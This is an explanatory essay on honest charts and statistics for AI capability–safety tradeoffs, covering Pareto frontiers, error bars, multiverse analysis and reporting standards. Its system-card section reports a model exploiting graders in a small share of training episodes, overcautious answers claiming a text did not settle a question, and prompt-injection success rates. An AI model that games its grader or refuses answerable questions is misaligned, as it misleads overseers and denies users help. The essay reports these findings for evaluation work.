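Designers often draw a line through the models on the Pareto frontier, and its shape can imply the existence of models that nobody has built. Suppose model X scores 0.9 on capability and 0.3 on safety, and model Y scores 0.6 on both. A staircase with corners at X and Y shows only tradeoffs that existing models achieve. A developer who needs a safety score of at least 0.4 has to use Y and accept its capability of 0.6.

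A straight line from X to Y also passes through a point with 0.75 on capability and 0.45 on safety. The developer could get those averages by sending each request to X or Y at random, so the line is defensible if both metrics are averages over requests. It is less defensible for safety in practice, because an attacker who keeps repeating a dangerous request will soon reach X. A smooth curve that bulges outward from the line requires a stronger assumption. Drawing it through 0.8 on capability and 0.5 on safety, for example, assumes that a model exists with scores no mixture of X and Y can match.

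The choice of line can change which models appear to be on the frontier. In the table from *Safety Tax*, no model dominates another, so a staircase would include all four. A straight line from the SafeChain model to the DirectRefusal model, however, passes through a harmful-response rate of about 11% at the original Qwen model's accuracy of 40.8%. The Qwen model's actual rate is 16.7%, so it would appear to be behind the frontier.

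Leaving out a baseline can move the frontier much farther. Plaut also tested 28 models and compressed versions without additional training, 19 of them open-weight and nine from OpenAI. The table lists the models on the frontier when Qwen 3 32B is the judge.

| Model | Helpfulness (0–3) | Safety (0–3) | On the frontier without OpenAI's models | On the frontier with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B Thinking, 4-bit | 2.81 | 1.73 | Yes | Yes |
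| Qwen 3 14B Thinking | 2.73 | 1.80 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.60 | 2.51 | Not included | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 2.49 | 2.62 | Not included | Yes |

Without OpenAI's models, the frontier ends at a safety score of 1.80, and a reader might take the downward-sloping line to mean that helpful agents cannot be much safer. GPT-5.1 scores 0.71 points higher than Qwen 3 14B on safety and only 0.13 points lower on helpfulness, so Plaut was right to include it in the plot of trained models. The exact positions are uncertain, partly because the judge was scoring a version of itself in the first row.

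### Hypervolume

Researchers who want to compare frontiers with a single number often use hypervolume. With two metrics, this is the area between the frontier and a reference point that stands for poor performance. For a single model with capability c and safety s, and a reference point (c₀, s₀) below both scores, it is the area of a rectangle:

$$H = (c - c_0)(s - s_0)$$

The reference point can determine which model ranks higher. Measured from (0, 0), X has an area of 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 and Y has an area of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. If the evaluator treats a capability of 0.5 as the minimum for a useful model and measures from (0.5, 0), X has an area of 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, twice Y's area of 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. With the safety reference at zero, the models tie when the capability reference is 0.3.

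The same thing happens when researchers measure how much a new model adds to a frontier. Measured from (0, 0), adding X to a frontier that contains only Y increases the area by 0.09, and adding Y to one that contains only X increases it by 0.18. Measured from (0.5, 0), X still adds 0.09 but Y adds only 0.03.

Hypervolume never ranks a dominated model above the model that dominates it, provided that the reference point is worse than both on every metric. When neither model dominates the other, hypervolume implies an exchange rate between the metrics, as any other index does. With the reference point at (0, 0), it ranks single models exactly as an equally weighted geometric mean of their scores does.

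### Does a Pareto plot avoid value judgments?

The usual argument for Pareto plots is that they show the available models and let readers decide how much safety is worth a point of capability, whereas an index fixes that tradeoff in advance. This argument holds for judging whether one model dominates another, which depends only on how the models rank on each metric. Any rescaling that preserves those rankings, such as taking logarithms or log-odds, leaves the same models on the frontier.

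However, dominance rarely narrows the choice of model much, and it helps less as the number of metrics grows. If two models are equally likely to win on each of several unrelated metrics, the chance that one dominates the other is 50% with two metrics but only about 3% with six. Most readers therefore look instead at how far apart the models are, how steeply the frontier falls, or where its "knee" is. The knee is the point beyond which each further gain in safety seems to require a much larger loss of capability, and readers may be inclined to recommend the model there as the best compromise.

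All these features depend on the scale of the axes. Consider four invented models that are all on the frontier:

| Model | Accuracy | Harmful-response rate | Points of harm removed per point of accuracy lost | Tenfold reductions per point of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 85% | 10% | – | – |
| Q | 80% | 1% | 1.8 | 0.20 |
| R | 75% | 0.1% | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| S | 60% | 0.01% | 0.006 | 0.07 |

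The last two columns compare each model with the one above it. On a linear axis, the frontier bends most sharply at Q, because nearly all the visible reduction in harm comes between P and Q. On a logarithmic axis, P, Q and R lie on a straight line and the frontier bends at R. A developer who releases the model at the bend would choose Q from the linear plot and R from the logarithmic one, and R gives a tenth as many harmful answers as Q.

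Both plots are valid. A linear axis is suitable if each harmful answer prevented is equally valuable, and a logarithmic axis is suitable if each tenfold reduction in harmful answers is equally valuable. By choosing an axis, the designer makes one of these judgments about harm.

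## How uncertainty is drawn and read

A dot on a scatter plot shows a score on a limited set of prompts. A different set would have put the dot somewhere else, so its position is less exact than it looks. Designers often add an error bar, a line through the dot or through the end of a bar, to show how far the score might move. An error bar can represent any of several quantities, some many times larger than others.

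### What an error bar can represent

Suppose a developer trains a model five times from different random starting points and gives each copy the same 400 questions. The copies score 76%, 78%, 80%, 82% and 84%. The developer publishes the middle one, with one of these error bars:

| Error bar | Length on each side of 80% | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation across questions | 40 points | How far single answers, each scored 0 or 100, lie from the average |
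| Standard error | 2 points | How far the average would typically move with 400 other questions of the same kind |
| 95% confidence interval | 3.9 points | A range from a method that captures the true average 95% of the time |
| Standard deviation across training runs | 3.2 points | How far the score moves when the developer repeats the training |

For a score p on n right-or-wrong questions, the standard error and the usual 95% interval are

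$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} \qquad\qquad p \pm 1.96 \times SE$$

Error bars need a label stating which quantity they show, because a reader who mistakes a standard error for a 95% interval will think the score is about twice as precise as it is. Readers can't infer the quantity from convention. Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman (2020), in *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects*, cite a review of *Nature Methods* in which 49% of error bars showed standard errors, 42% showed standard deviations and 5% had no explanation. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) has a checklist on which authors are asked to state the quantity, how it was calculated and the source of the variation.

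The right error bar depends on the claim. To claim that a released model is safe, a developer needs to know how its score would vary with other prompts. To claim that a training method barely reduces capability, the developer also needs several training runs, since one run may have scored well by chance.

The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. Evan Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated standard errors for Anthropic models on tests with related questions. MGSM, for example, repeats 250 mathematics problems in several languages, for a total of 2,500 questions. Allowing for the repetition raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On DROP, which has many questions about each passage, the standard error roughly tripled. The formula would also understate the standard error on a safety test that rewords each dangerous request ten times.

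Many evaluation reports have omitted error bars. In 2021, Agarwal and colleagues criticized reinforcement-learning research for comparing algorithms by single average scores from a few training runs. Miller later described an industry habit of printing the highest score in bold without testing whether the lead was significant. A few months after that, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) wrote in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that benchmarks still rarely quantified uncertainty. Some current reports, such as Reflection AI's on Beam, do give confidence intervals.

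### Comparing two models on the same questions

Suppose safety training lowers a model's accuracy from 85% to 82% on 1,000 questions. The separate 95% intervals run from 82.8% to 87.2% before training and from 79.6% to 84.4% afterwards. They overlap, so a reader might conclude that the training had no clear effect. The results for individual questions are more informative:

| | Correct after training | Wrong after training |
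|---|---|---|
| Correct before training | 800 | 50 |
| Wrong before training | 20 | 130 |

Let dᵢ be the change on question i: −1 if the model lost a correct answer, +1 if it gained one and 0 otherwise. The standard error of the average change, d̄, is

$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{\sum_i (d_i-\bar d)^2}{n-1}}$$

The paired standard error is 0.83 points, so the 95% interval for the loss runs from 1.4 to 4.6 points and excludes zero. Treating the scores as coming from two unrelated tests would give a standard error of 1.66 points and an interval from −0.3 to 6.3. Pairing halves the standard error here because the model finds mostly the same questions hard before and after training. Miller calls this gain in precision "free" because it requires no extra questions, and recommends publishing the interval for the difference.

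Checking whether two confidence intervals overlap is a poor test of whether the scores are equal, even when the models answer different questions. If the scores have equal standard errors, their 95% intervals overlap until the scores are 3.92 standard errors apart, but a difference of 2.77 standard errors is significant at the 5% level. Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, therefore draw 83.4% intervals, which stop overlapping at about the point where the difference becomes significant. They still prefer an interval for the difference itself.

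Miller's invented example of two models, Galleon and Dreadnought, shows how intervals can change how people read a results table. Dreadnought wins two of the three tests, both by larger margins than Galleon wins the third, but only Galleon's win is statistically significant.

| Test | Galleon's lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (5,000 questions) | +2.5 points | +1.2 to +3.8 |
| HumanEval (164 questions) | −3.1 points | −7.2 to +1.0 |
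| MGSM (2,500 questions) | −2.7 points | −6.1 to +0.7 |

The HumanEval interval doesn't show that the models are equal at coding either, because it includes a 7-point deficit. A small test will often find no significant loss simply because it is small, so that result alone doesn't show that safety training had no alignment tax. To show that capability survived, a developer should decide beforehand how large a loss is negligible, say 2 points, and check that the whole interval lies within that limit. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this kind of equivalence test, along with a null test that compares two samples from the same model.

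Panels with more models require more caution. Ten models make 45 pairs, so even if all ten were equally good, about two pairs would appear significantly different at the 5% level.

### No harmful responses in 150 trials

A model that gives no harmful responses in 150 trials gets a bar of zero height. The usual formula also gives a standard error of zero, because the observed rate is zero, so the figure appears to show a perfectly safe model with no uncertainty.

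To find out what the result actually rules out, suppose the true harmful-response rate is p and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no harmful responses is (1 − p)¹⁵⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit:

$$(1-p)^{150} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/150} \approx 0.020$$

The data are therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 2%, or 20,000 harmful answers per million such requests. An exact two-sided interval ends at 2.4%. When no trial produces a harmful response, the upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials, so an evaluator would need about 3,000 such trials to bring it down to 0.1%.

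Differences between small counts are just as weak. Suppose a second model gives three harmful responses in 150 trials. A chart would show 0% against 2%, but if the two models were equally safe, all three harmful responses would come from the same model about a quarter of the time.

Bowyer and colleagues tested the usual formula on simulated evaluations in which they knew the true success rate. With 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, averaged over success rates from 0 to 1. The formula does much worse near 0 and 1, where most safety results lie. If a model's true harmful-response rate is 1%, 37% of 100-prompt tests will find no harmful responses, and the formula will then give a zero-width interval that misses the true rate. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals, which common software can calculate and which keep a sensible width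 when the observed rate is zero. For 0 out of 150, the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 2.5%.

### How readers interpret error bars

A correct and clearly labeled interval can still mislead. Hofman and colleagues asked online participants to imagine competing for 250 "Ice Dollars" by sliding a boulder across ice. Participants could rent a special boulder that slid 104 metres on average, compared with 100 metres for the standard one. Individual slides had a standard deviation of 15.3 metres, so the special boulder would beat a standard one only 57% of the time.

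Some participants saw 95% confidence intervals for the two averages, which were narrow because each average came from 1,000 slides. Others saw 95% prediction intervals, which cover the range of individual slides. Among the 1,743 people analyzed, those who saw confidence intervals thought, on average, that they would win 86% of the time with the special boulder and offered 80 Ice Dollars for it. Those who saw prediction intervals thought they would win 67% of the time and offered 50. The boulder was worth 17.5 Ice Dollars to someone maximizing expected winnings. Describing both kinds of interval in the caption narrowed the gap in offers to 72 Ice Dollars with confidence intervals and 54 with prediction intervals.

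The confidence-interval chart also had a much shorter axis, so the 4-metre difference looked larger. In a second experiment, with 1,830 people in the analysis, participants offered an average of 70 Ice Dollars when they saw confidence intervals on the long axis, 88 when they saw them on the short axis, and 52 when they saw prediction intervals. The axis therefore explains only part of the effect. When the true chance of winning rose from 57% to 76%, the average estimate among people who saw short-axis confidence intervals rose by only 3 points.

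Training in statistics doesn't prevent the mistake. *An illusion of predictability in scientific results* (Zhang, Heck and colleagues, 2023) reports three randomized experiments with medical professionals, data scientists and university faculty. These experts also overestimated effects when a chart showed only the uncertainty in the averages, and were more accurate when it also showed individual variation.

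Dean Eckles (2023), in *confusions about inference prediction and probability of superiority*, accepts that experts confuse the two kinds of uncertainty but criticizes a measure used in both studies, the chance that a random treated case beats a random untreated one. If a treatment helps everyone slightly and people differ greatly, that chance is barely above 50%, even though everyone would be right to take the treatment. Evaluators of AI models can mostly avoid this problem by comparing results on the same prompt. In the example above, safety training changed the result on only 70 of 1,000 questions, which a reader could not tell from a significant 3-point loss.

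How much individual variation matters depends on the decision. Someone choosing a model for a single task has a problem similar to that of the boulder players. A developer that serves millions of requests cares mainly about the average, so a confidence interval is the right choice.

When a bar shows an average, the data lie on both sides of its end. But Newman and Scholl found in 2012 that people think a value inside the bar is more likely to belong to the data than a value outside it. Reimann, in *Perception of means in bar charts*, distinguishes this bias from the belief that the end of the bar is the upper limit of the data. In *The Uniformity Fallacy*, people drew the data they thought lay behind a graph. One in five treated the end of the bar as the upper limit, and one in three wrongly assumed that the data were spread evenly over their range.

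These mistakes could hide rare, severe failures. In the earlier audit example, the model that scores 10 in 1% of sessions has a bar at 0.1, and a reader who takes that for the upper limit would think no session went badly. Hofman and colleagues used dots in their charts to avoid the within-the-bar bias. In other designs, emphasizing the average can also distract readers from the spread. *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions* (Kale, Kay and Hullman, 2020) compared four kinds of uncertainty display with and without a mark for the mean, and found that adding the mark slightly biased both estimates and decisions.

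### Uncertainty in averages and ranks

The uncertainty of a composite index comes from its components, and the smallest test often contributes most of it. Suppose a model scores 90% on 150 safety prompts and 80% on 5,000 capability questions. The standard errors are 2.4 and 0.6 points. The equally weighted average of the two scores has a standard error of 1.3 points, and the safety test accounts for about 95% of its variance.

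Longjohn and colleagues used bootstrapping to estimate the uncertainty in an index and a ranking. The method randomly draws a new set of test items from each task's original items, allowing repeats, then recalculates every model's average and rank. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives an interval. They applied it to 16 image models on 19 tasks. The table shows three of the models.

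| Model | Average accuracy | 95% interval for rank by average accuracy | Average of its ranks on the 19 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sup-Rotation | 68.0% | 1 to 2 | 3.8 |
| Sup-Exemplar | 67.6% | 1 to 2 | 3.9 |
| Rotation | 60.4% | 6 to 6 | 4.9 |

A leaderboard would put Sup-Rotation first, but its estimated lead is 0.3 points with an interval from −0.1 to 0.8, so the order of the top two is unsettled. The researchers had access only to published accuracies, so they simulated the individual answers. The simulation could not capture whether the models tend to fail on the same images, so the real interval may be narrower. A correlation of 0.5 between the two models' scores would shrink the interval to about 70% of its simulated width.

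The intervals also don't account for the choice of formula. Ranking by average position across tasks would put Rotation third among the six models that the paper highlights, even though its sixth place looks certain. Normalizing the accuracies puts Sup-Exemplar ahead of Sup-Rotation. Resampling the questions doesn't account for the choice of models either, which is one reason correlations in small panels are so unstable.

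### Clutter and errors that the bars leave out

Designers sometimes omit error bars because they clutter a figure. A figure comparing two models on six metrics would need 12. Plotting an interval for the difference on each metric would take only six, and would show what most readers want to know, which is how the models differ. Hofman and colleagues drew most of their own results twice, once with each kind of error bar, but conceded that doubling the plots in every paper would burden authors and readers. Miller's tables put the standard error in parentheses under each score, which takes no space in the figure.

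More seriously, sampling error may be the smaller part of the problem. Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that a safety score can depend heavily on the judge model and its instructions. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than ones that included this variation, so the corrected errors were about two to three times as large.

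Adding prompts makes the usual 95% interval less likely to contain the true rate, because the interval shrinks while the judge's error stays the same. Suppose the true harmful-response rate is 5% and the choice of judge typically shifts the measured rate by 2 percentage points in either direction. With 200 prompts, the interval extends 3 points each way and contains the true rate about 77% of the time. With 20,000 prompts, it extends 0.3 points each way and contains the true rate about 12% of the time.

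Judges can also be wrong in a consistent direction. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that most evaluators either treat a judge's verdicts as the truth or apply rough corrections, and proposes building the judge's error rates into the estimate. If a judge catches 90% of harmful answers but also flags 2% of harmless ones, a model that gives harmful answers 1% of the time will appear to do so 2.9% of the time, and most of the flagged answers will be harmless.

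Given this objection, a paper should state what its interval covers rather than leave the interval out. A lead within sampling error is unproven even if the judge is perfect. Some of the judge's errors also cancel when the same judge scores both models, but not if it makes different errors on each. This could happen if safety training makes refusals longer and the judge tends to mistake long refusals for harmful answers.

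## Practices for honest multi-metric figures

Stating what an error bar covers takes one sentence in a caption. Many other ways to avoid misleading readers about an alignment tradeoff take almost as little effort, although the evidence for them varies. Some follow from arithmetic, some are supported by experiments on chart readers, and some are only reasonable judgments.

### A procedure for making the figure

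The word in parentheses after each step gives its main support.

1. Choose the metrics, baseline models, axis ranges and any index formula before seeing the results (judgment). A developer who chooses afterwards can pick whatever favours its own model. If a sensible axis range depends on the scores, the developer can fix a rule instead, such as "start at 90% if every score is above 95%".

2. Print the raw values, including the number of prompts (mathematics). Anyone who knows that a model gave 10 harmful answers to 200 prompts can work out the percentage, the odds and a confidence interval. Someone who knows only that its min–max score is 0.5 can't work out any of these. Raw values don't cancel out a misleading design, though, as Correll and colleagues found with shortened axes.

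3. Make "better" point the same way on every metric, and label the direction (experiment). Counting successes instead of failures is safer than flipping the axis, which led to mostly wrong answers in the experiment by Rho and colleagues. The advice to add a label rests only on judgment.

4. If the metrics need normalizing, use fixed references and give their date and version (mathematics). Under min–max, swapping one losing model for another reversed the order of A and B, which can't happen with fixed references. The tested models need dates too. *EvalSafetyGap* points out that one product name can cover changing weights, system prompts, filters and tools, and recommends recording the access date and the exact model identifier.

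5. Show the components beside any index (mathematics). X and Y have the same average, and only the components show how different they are.

6. State the index's exchange rate in words (judgment). For RepBend's Overall score, the sentence would be "One point on a harmless-prompt set counts as much as four points on a coding benchmark." The rate follows from the formula, but it is unclear whether seeing it helps readers make better decisions. The evaluator should also explain the weights, which *EvalSafetyGap* says should depend on the decision that the index is meant to inform.

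7. Draw an aligned dot plot, or small multiples if the units differ (experiment). Small multiples are a set of small charts with the same design. Readers judge positions more accurately than areas, and a dot plot has no polygon whose size depends on the order of the axes.

8. Mark the models and metrics that are missing (judgment). An empty row labeled "not tested" is better than no row, because readers can't notice the absence of a test they have never heard of.

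### Models X and Y redrawn

Suppose each of the six metrics for X and Y comes from a 500-prompt test. The capability tests are multiple-choice with four options, and the safety tests count failures.

| Test | X | Y | Plotted values for X and Y | Difference, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics questions, correct | 450 | 300 | 90% and 60% | X better by 30 points (25 to 35) |
| Science questions, correct | 450 | 300 | 90% and 60% | X better by 30 points (25 to 35) |
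| Programming questions, correct | 450 | 300 | 90% and 60% | X better by 30 points (25 to 35) |
| Dangerous requests, harmful answers | 350 | 200 | 30% and 60% | Y better by 30 points (24 to 36) |
| Prompt injections, successful attacks | 350 | 200 | 30% and 60% | Y better by 30 points (24 to 36) |
| Private records, leaks | 350 | 200 | 30% and 60% | Y better by 30 points (24 to 36) |

The intervals treat the two models' results as unrelated, so paired intervals would usually be narrower.

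The dot plot has one row per test and a horizontal axis from 0% to 100%. Each row has a filled dot for X and a hollow dot for Y, and a thin line through each dot shows its interval. A faint vertical mark at 25% on the capability rows shows the score from guessing. No lines connect the rows. A wider gap separates the capability tests from the safety tests, so readers see X's three dots on the right in the upper group and on the left in the lower one.

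The gap and the order of the rows affect what readers notice. *The Arrangement of Marks Impacts Afforded Messages*, by Fygenson, Franconeri and Bertini, describes a bar chart of COVID-19 cases in five counties that sorted the bars by height instead of date, so cases seemed to fall steadily. In each of the paper's four experiments, at least 130 people chose which of four bar charts made a given message most obvious. The charts varied in the order, spacing, stacking and colour of their bars. The experiments measured what readers notice, not how accurately they judge it, and they tested bars instead of dots. The findings are still a good reason to fix the layout in advance, along with the metrics.

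The figure could carry this caption:

> This figure compares models X and Y on six tests of 500 prompts each, run on 1 December 2026. Farther right is better in every row. Safety rows show the share of prompts without a failure. Lines show 95% intervals that account for the choice of prompts but not for errors by the AI judge that scored the safety tests. X leads by 30 points on every capability test, and Y leads by 30 points on every safety test. They tie on an equally weighted average because it lets one point of capability offset one point of safety. We did not measure over-refusal. We left out model Z, which has no science score.

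This is long for a caption, but the dots alone don't contain any of the information about dates, judges, weights or missing models.

### Checking whether a conclusion depends on the choices

An evaluator who wants to conclude that Y is better than X overall should check whether that conclusion holds under other reasonable ways of combining the same scores.

Saisana, Saltelli and Tarantola (2005), in *Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis techniques*, proposed two ways to check the quality of composite indicators, such as the indices statisticians use to rank countries. Uncertainty analysis measures how much a ranking changes when the builder of an index varies the choices behind it. Sensitivity analysis identifies which choices change the ranking most.

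Psychologists developed a similar method called multiverse analysis. *Increasing Transparency* (Steegen et al., 2016) applied it to a study reporting that fertility was related to religiosity differently in single women and women in relationships (p = 0.012). The study's researchers had made five choices that could reasonably have gone another way, such as which days of the menstrual cycle counted as fertile and whether a woman who was dating counted as single. The options made 180 combinations, but 60 of them included choices that contradicted each other. Only 7 of the other 120 gave a statistically significant result.

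An evaluator can do the same for an AI comparison:

1. Write down the conclusion, here "Y ranks above X".
2. List the defensible scales, normalizations, ways of averaging, weights and panels, with a reason for each.
3. Remove combinations that make no sense.
4. Recalculate the result under every remaining combination.
5. Report how often the conclusion holds and which choice affects it most.

For X and Y, the list might include plain scores, capability scores corrected for guessing, and log-odds. The evaluator could use an arithmetic or geometric mean and weight capability at 40%, 50% or 60%. That makes 18 combinations. Three take a geometric mean of log-odds, which doesn't work because log-odds are negative for scores below 50%, so 15 remain. None of these methods uses other models' scores, so the choice of panel doesn't affect them. If the list included min–max, the evaluator would have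 to repeat the min–max calculations for every defensible panel.

The table shows which model ranks higher under each combination.

| Weight on capability | Plain scores, arithmetic | Plain scores, geometric | Corrected for guessing, arithmetic | Corrected for guessing, geometric | Log-odds, arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| 50% | Tie | Y | X | Y | X |
| 60% | X | Y | X | X | X |

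Y ranks higher in 8 of the 15 combinations and X in 6, with one tie. The weight on capability matters most, because Y always wins at 40% and X wins four times out of five at 60%. The conclusion that Y is better is therefore not robust in general, but it holds for every method on the list if capability gets 40% of the weight.

### Why the share is not a probability

Y's 53% share depends on what the evaluator put on the list, so it is not the probability that Y is the better model. Adding a capability weight of 30% would raise the share to 13 of 20, or 65%. Adding 70% instead would lower it to 8 of 20, or 40%, even though neither addition would provide new information about the models.

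The combinations are also not independent, since all 15 use the same test results. If the judge model scored X too harshly, the error would affect every combination. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman call this mistake the "illusion of probability" in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*. An alternative is to treat every result that occurs as possible, provided that every combination on the list is justified. Rohrer and colleagues note that researchers tend to find this interpretation unattractive, probably because journals prefer clear confirmation. For X and Y, it correctly implies that either model could reasonably rank first.

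Calculation cannot always settle disagreements about the list. Rohrer and colleagues describe two teams that ran this kind of analysis on the same three data sets about teenagers and digital technology. One team concluded that any link with well-being was small. The other questioned some of the first team's decisions and found a substantial negative link between social media use and girls' well-being.

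*A traveler's guide to the multiverse* (Del Giudice and Gangestad, 2021) offers a way to decide what belongs on the list by distinguishing options that are equivalent in principle, options that are not, and cases where researchers can't tell. It recommends treating the analysis as exploratory in the last case. In an AI comparison, a developer who believes capability should never make up for poor safety has a principled reason to leave out the arithmetic mean. Hard prompts and representative prompts are not equivalent either, because they are used to answer different questions, so each set needs its own analysis.

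### What existing standards require

Several standards for AI research and safety reports cover some of these practices. Their guidance is strongest on uncertainty and includes very little about charts or averages.

| Document | What it covers | Uncertainty | Figures | Combined scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS checklist | Research papers | Error bars with a stated source and method, or a reason for omitting them | No symmetric bars that reach impossible values | No requirement |
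| BenchmarkCards | Benchmarks | No separate field | No requirement | The formula for each score and a guide to interpreting it |
| STREAM | Model reports on chemical and biological risks | An interval, its confidence level and the number of runs | Clear text labels | A reason for the choice of summary statistic |
| EvalSafetyGap's outcome table | Defences against jailbreaks | Evidence that the judge is reliable | No requirement | Harm, usefulness and over-refusal in separate columns |

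The machine-learning conference NeurIPS introduced a checklist for submitted papers in 2021. The 2026 version warns against error bars that extend below zero for an error rate, a common problem when harmful responses are rare. NeurIPS rejects papers that omit the checklist, but authors may answer "no" to a question if they give a good reason. A paper can satisfy every item and still include a radar chart with undisclosed axis ranges.

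It is also unclear how much the rules on error bars help. Recht (2025), in *Standard error of what now*, complains that nobody has explained why, or whether, they improve machine-learning papers. A review of 445 benchmark articles, cited in *EvalSafetyGap*, found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results, but this does not show whether the checklist made the practice more common.

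*BenchmarkCards* (Sokol, Daly and colleagues, 2024) proposes a standard document for each benchmark, with fields for its metrics, baseline results, limitations and unsuitable uses. These cards describe tests rather than models' results, so they would be a good place to publish fixed references. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) uses the same name for a different document, which records assumptions about deployment, such as whether a person reviews the model's output before anyone acts on it.

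STREAM comes closest to a standard for system cards. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed *STREAM (ChemBio)* with 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Under STREAM, developers should state what results would disprove their conclusions and whether they registered those conditions in advance. They should also report results under alternative test conditions, partly to discourage them from publishing only the favourable ones. McCaslin and colleagues expect the mean and maximum scores to be the most informative statistics in most cases, since a single dangerous answer can matter even if the average is reassuring. STREAM scores measure only how clearly a developer reports its tests, so a clear report of a poor test can get full marks.

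The outcome table proposed in the survey *EvalSafetyGap* is the most relevant to alignment tradeoffs. It would show harmful answers, usefulness on harmless requests and over-refusal together, along with the number of attempts allowed to attackers and the model version. Developers have not agreed to follow it as a standard.

### What readers can check in a system card

Published numbers let outside readers redo the arithmetic. For example, Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that the model did not assist with 97.98% of harmful single-turn requests through the programming interface and 99.17% on the claude.ai website. The failure rates are therefore 2.02% and 0.83%, so the model failed about 2.4 times as often through the programming interface.

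Readers can also find losses that an overall conclusion would hide. Anthropic concludes that Opus 4.8 improved on Opus 4.7 on most alignment metrics. But when the models operated a computer with safeguards on, attackers allowed 200 prompt injection attempts succeeded 57% of the time against Opus 4.8, compared with 14.3% against Opus 4.7.

Readers need the number of attempts to understand this result. If attempts succeeded independently, those rates would correspond to about 0.4% and 0.08% per attempt, and both bars would almost disappear on an axis from 0% to 100%. This conversion is only a rough illustration, because real attackers learn from their failures.

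One of the card's bias tests shows why figures should show components separately. Opus 4.8's bias scores stayed close to zero, but a chart of bias alone would hide a drop in accuracy on questions whose text contained the answer, from 88% to 81% to 72% over recent versions. When Opus 4.8 got one of these questions wrong, it nearly always answered that the text didn't settle the matter. Anthropic considers this harmless overcaution, which seems reasonable, but it still makes the model less useful.

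Outside readers can't check the scoring as easily. Opus 4.7 judged how well its successor followed Anthropic's constitution, and Anthropic acknowledges that the scores may reflect the older model's biases. The company tested whether the judge favored work labeled as Claude's, but that test wouldn't reveal mistakes both models make because they had similar training. Readers would need the transcripts and a judge from another developer to look for those mistakes.

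Two methods in the card also give different rates for similar behaviour. In about 0.1% of training episodes, Opus 4.8 speculated in its written reasoning about satisfying a grader in ways that departed from the task's intent. An analysis of the model's internal activity found signs of exploiting the grader in about 0.5% of episodes, though that figure includes cases Anthropic considers benign. Both figures belong in the card, but readers can't tell which is more accurate.

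Anthropic also reworded its threshold for one kind of chemical and biological risk, and reports that Opus 4.8 falls below the new version. Readers can compare the two wordings, but they can't tell from the result whether the model falls below the old threshold. Reporting the result against both versions would solve this.

### Short answers, crowded figures and gaming

Busy readers can have a short answer as long as it includes the condition it depends on, such as "X is more capable, Y is safer, and the overall ranking depends on the weights." A minimum standard allows an even shorter answer. If a developer requires a score of at least 50% on every safety test, only Y qualifies.

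People often skip crowded figures and long captions, and Rohrer and colleagues worry that readers can't make sense of hundreds of results from a multiverse analysis. The main figure should therefore be small, with the full table and the sensitivity analysis in an appendix. If an axis exaggerates a difference, designers should change the axis rather than rely on a caveat, because even people who had learned about truncated axes still misjudged charts that used them.

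The most serious objection is that developers can game any procedure. A developer can run the tests privately and then write a plan that it claims to have made in advance, or fill the list of defensible options with slight variations that all favour its model. *Crowdsourcing multiverse analyses* (2025) acknowledges that researchers can still add or omit options selectively, and proposes asking a wider group to suggest options. An AI developer could similarly ask outside evaluators to submit weights and normalizations before anyone runs the tests. For details too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend showing them to an independent body and including its statement in the report.

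Neither measure would stop a developer determined to mislead readers, who could also leave out the sensitivity analysis if it gave an unwelcome result. Publishing raw scores is the best protection, because critics can then repeat the analysis with their own list, as the second team did with the data on teenagers.

### A one-page version

A one-page summary has room for perhaps four metrics. The developer should choose them before seeing the results, then add the metric with the largest loss if it isn't already included. Otherwise, an accurate summary could still show only gains.

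The text should put the gain and the loss next to each other in the same units, and say what would change the ranking. For X and Y, it could read:

> X answered 90% of questions correctly on each capability test, and Y answered 60%. X failed on 70% of prompts on each safety test, and Y failed on 40%. Each rate could differ by about 4 points with another set of prompts. Y ranked higher in 8 of 15 reasonable ways of combining the scores and X in 6, depending mainly on the weight given to capability. We ran the tests on 1 December 2026. We did not measure over-refusal. The appendix has the full results.

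If this is still too long, the developer should first cut the sentence about combined scores. Readers can do without a ranking, but they need both the gain and the loss to see the tradeoff.
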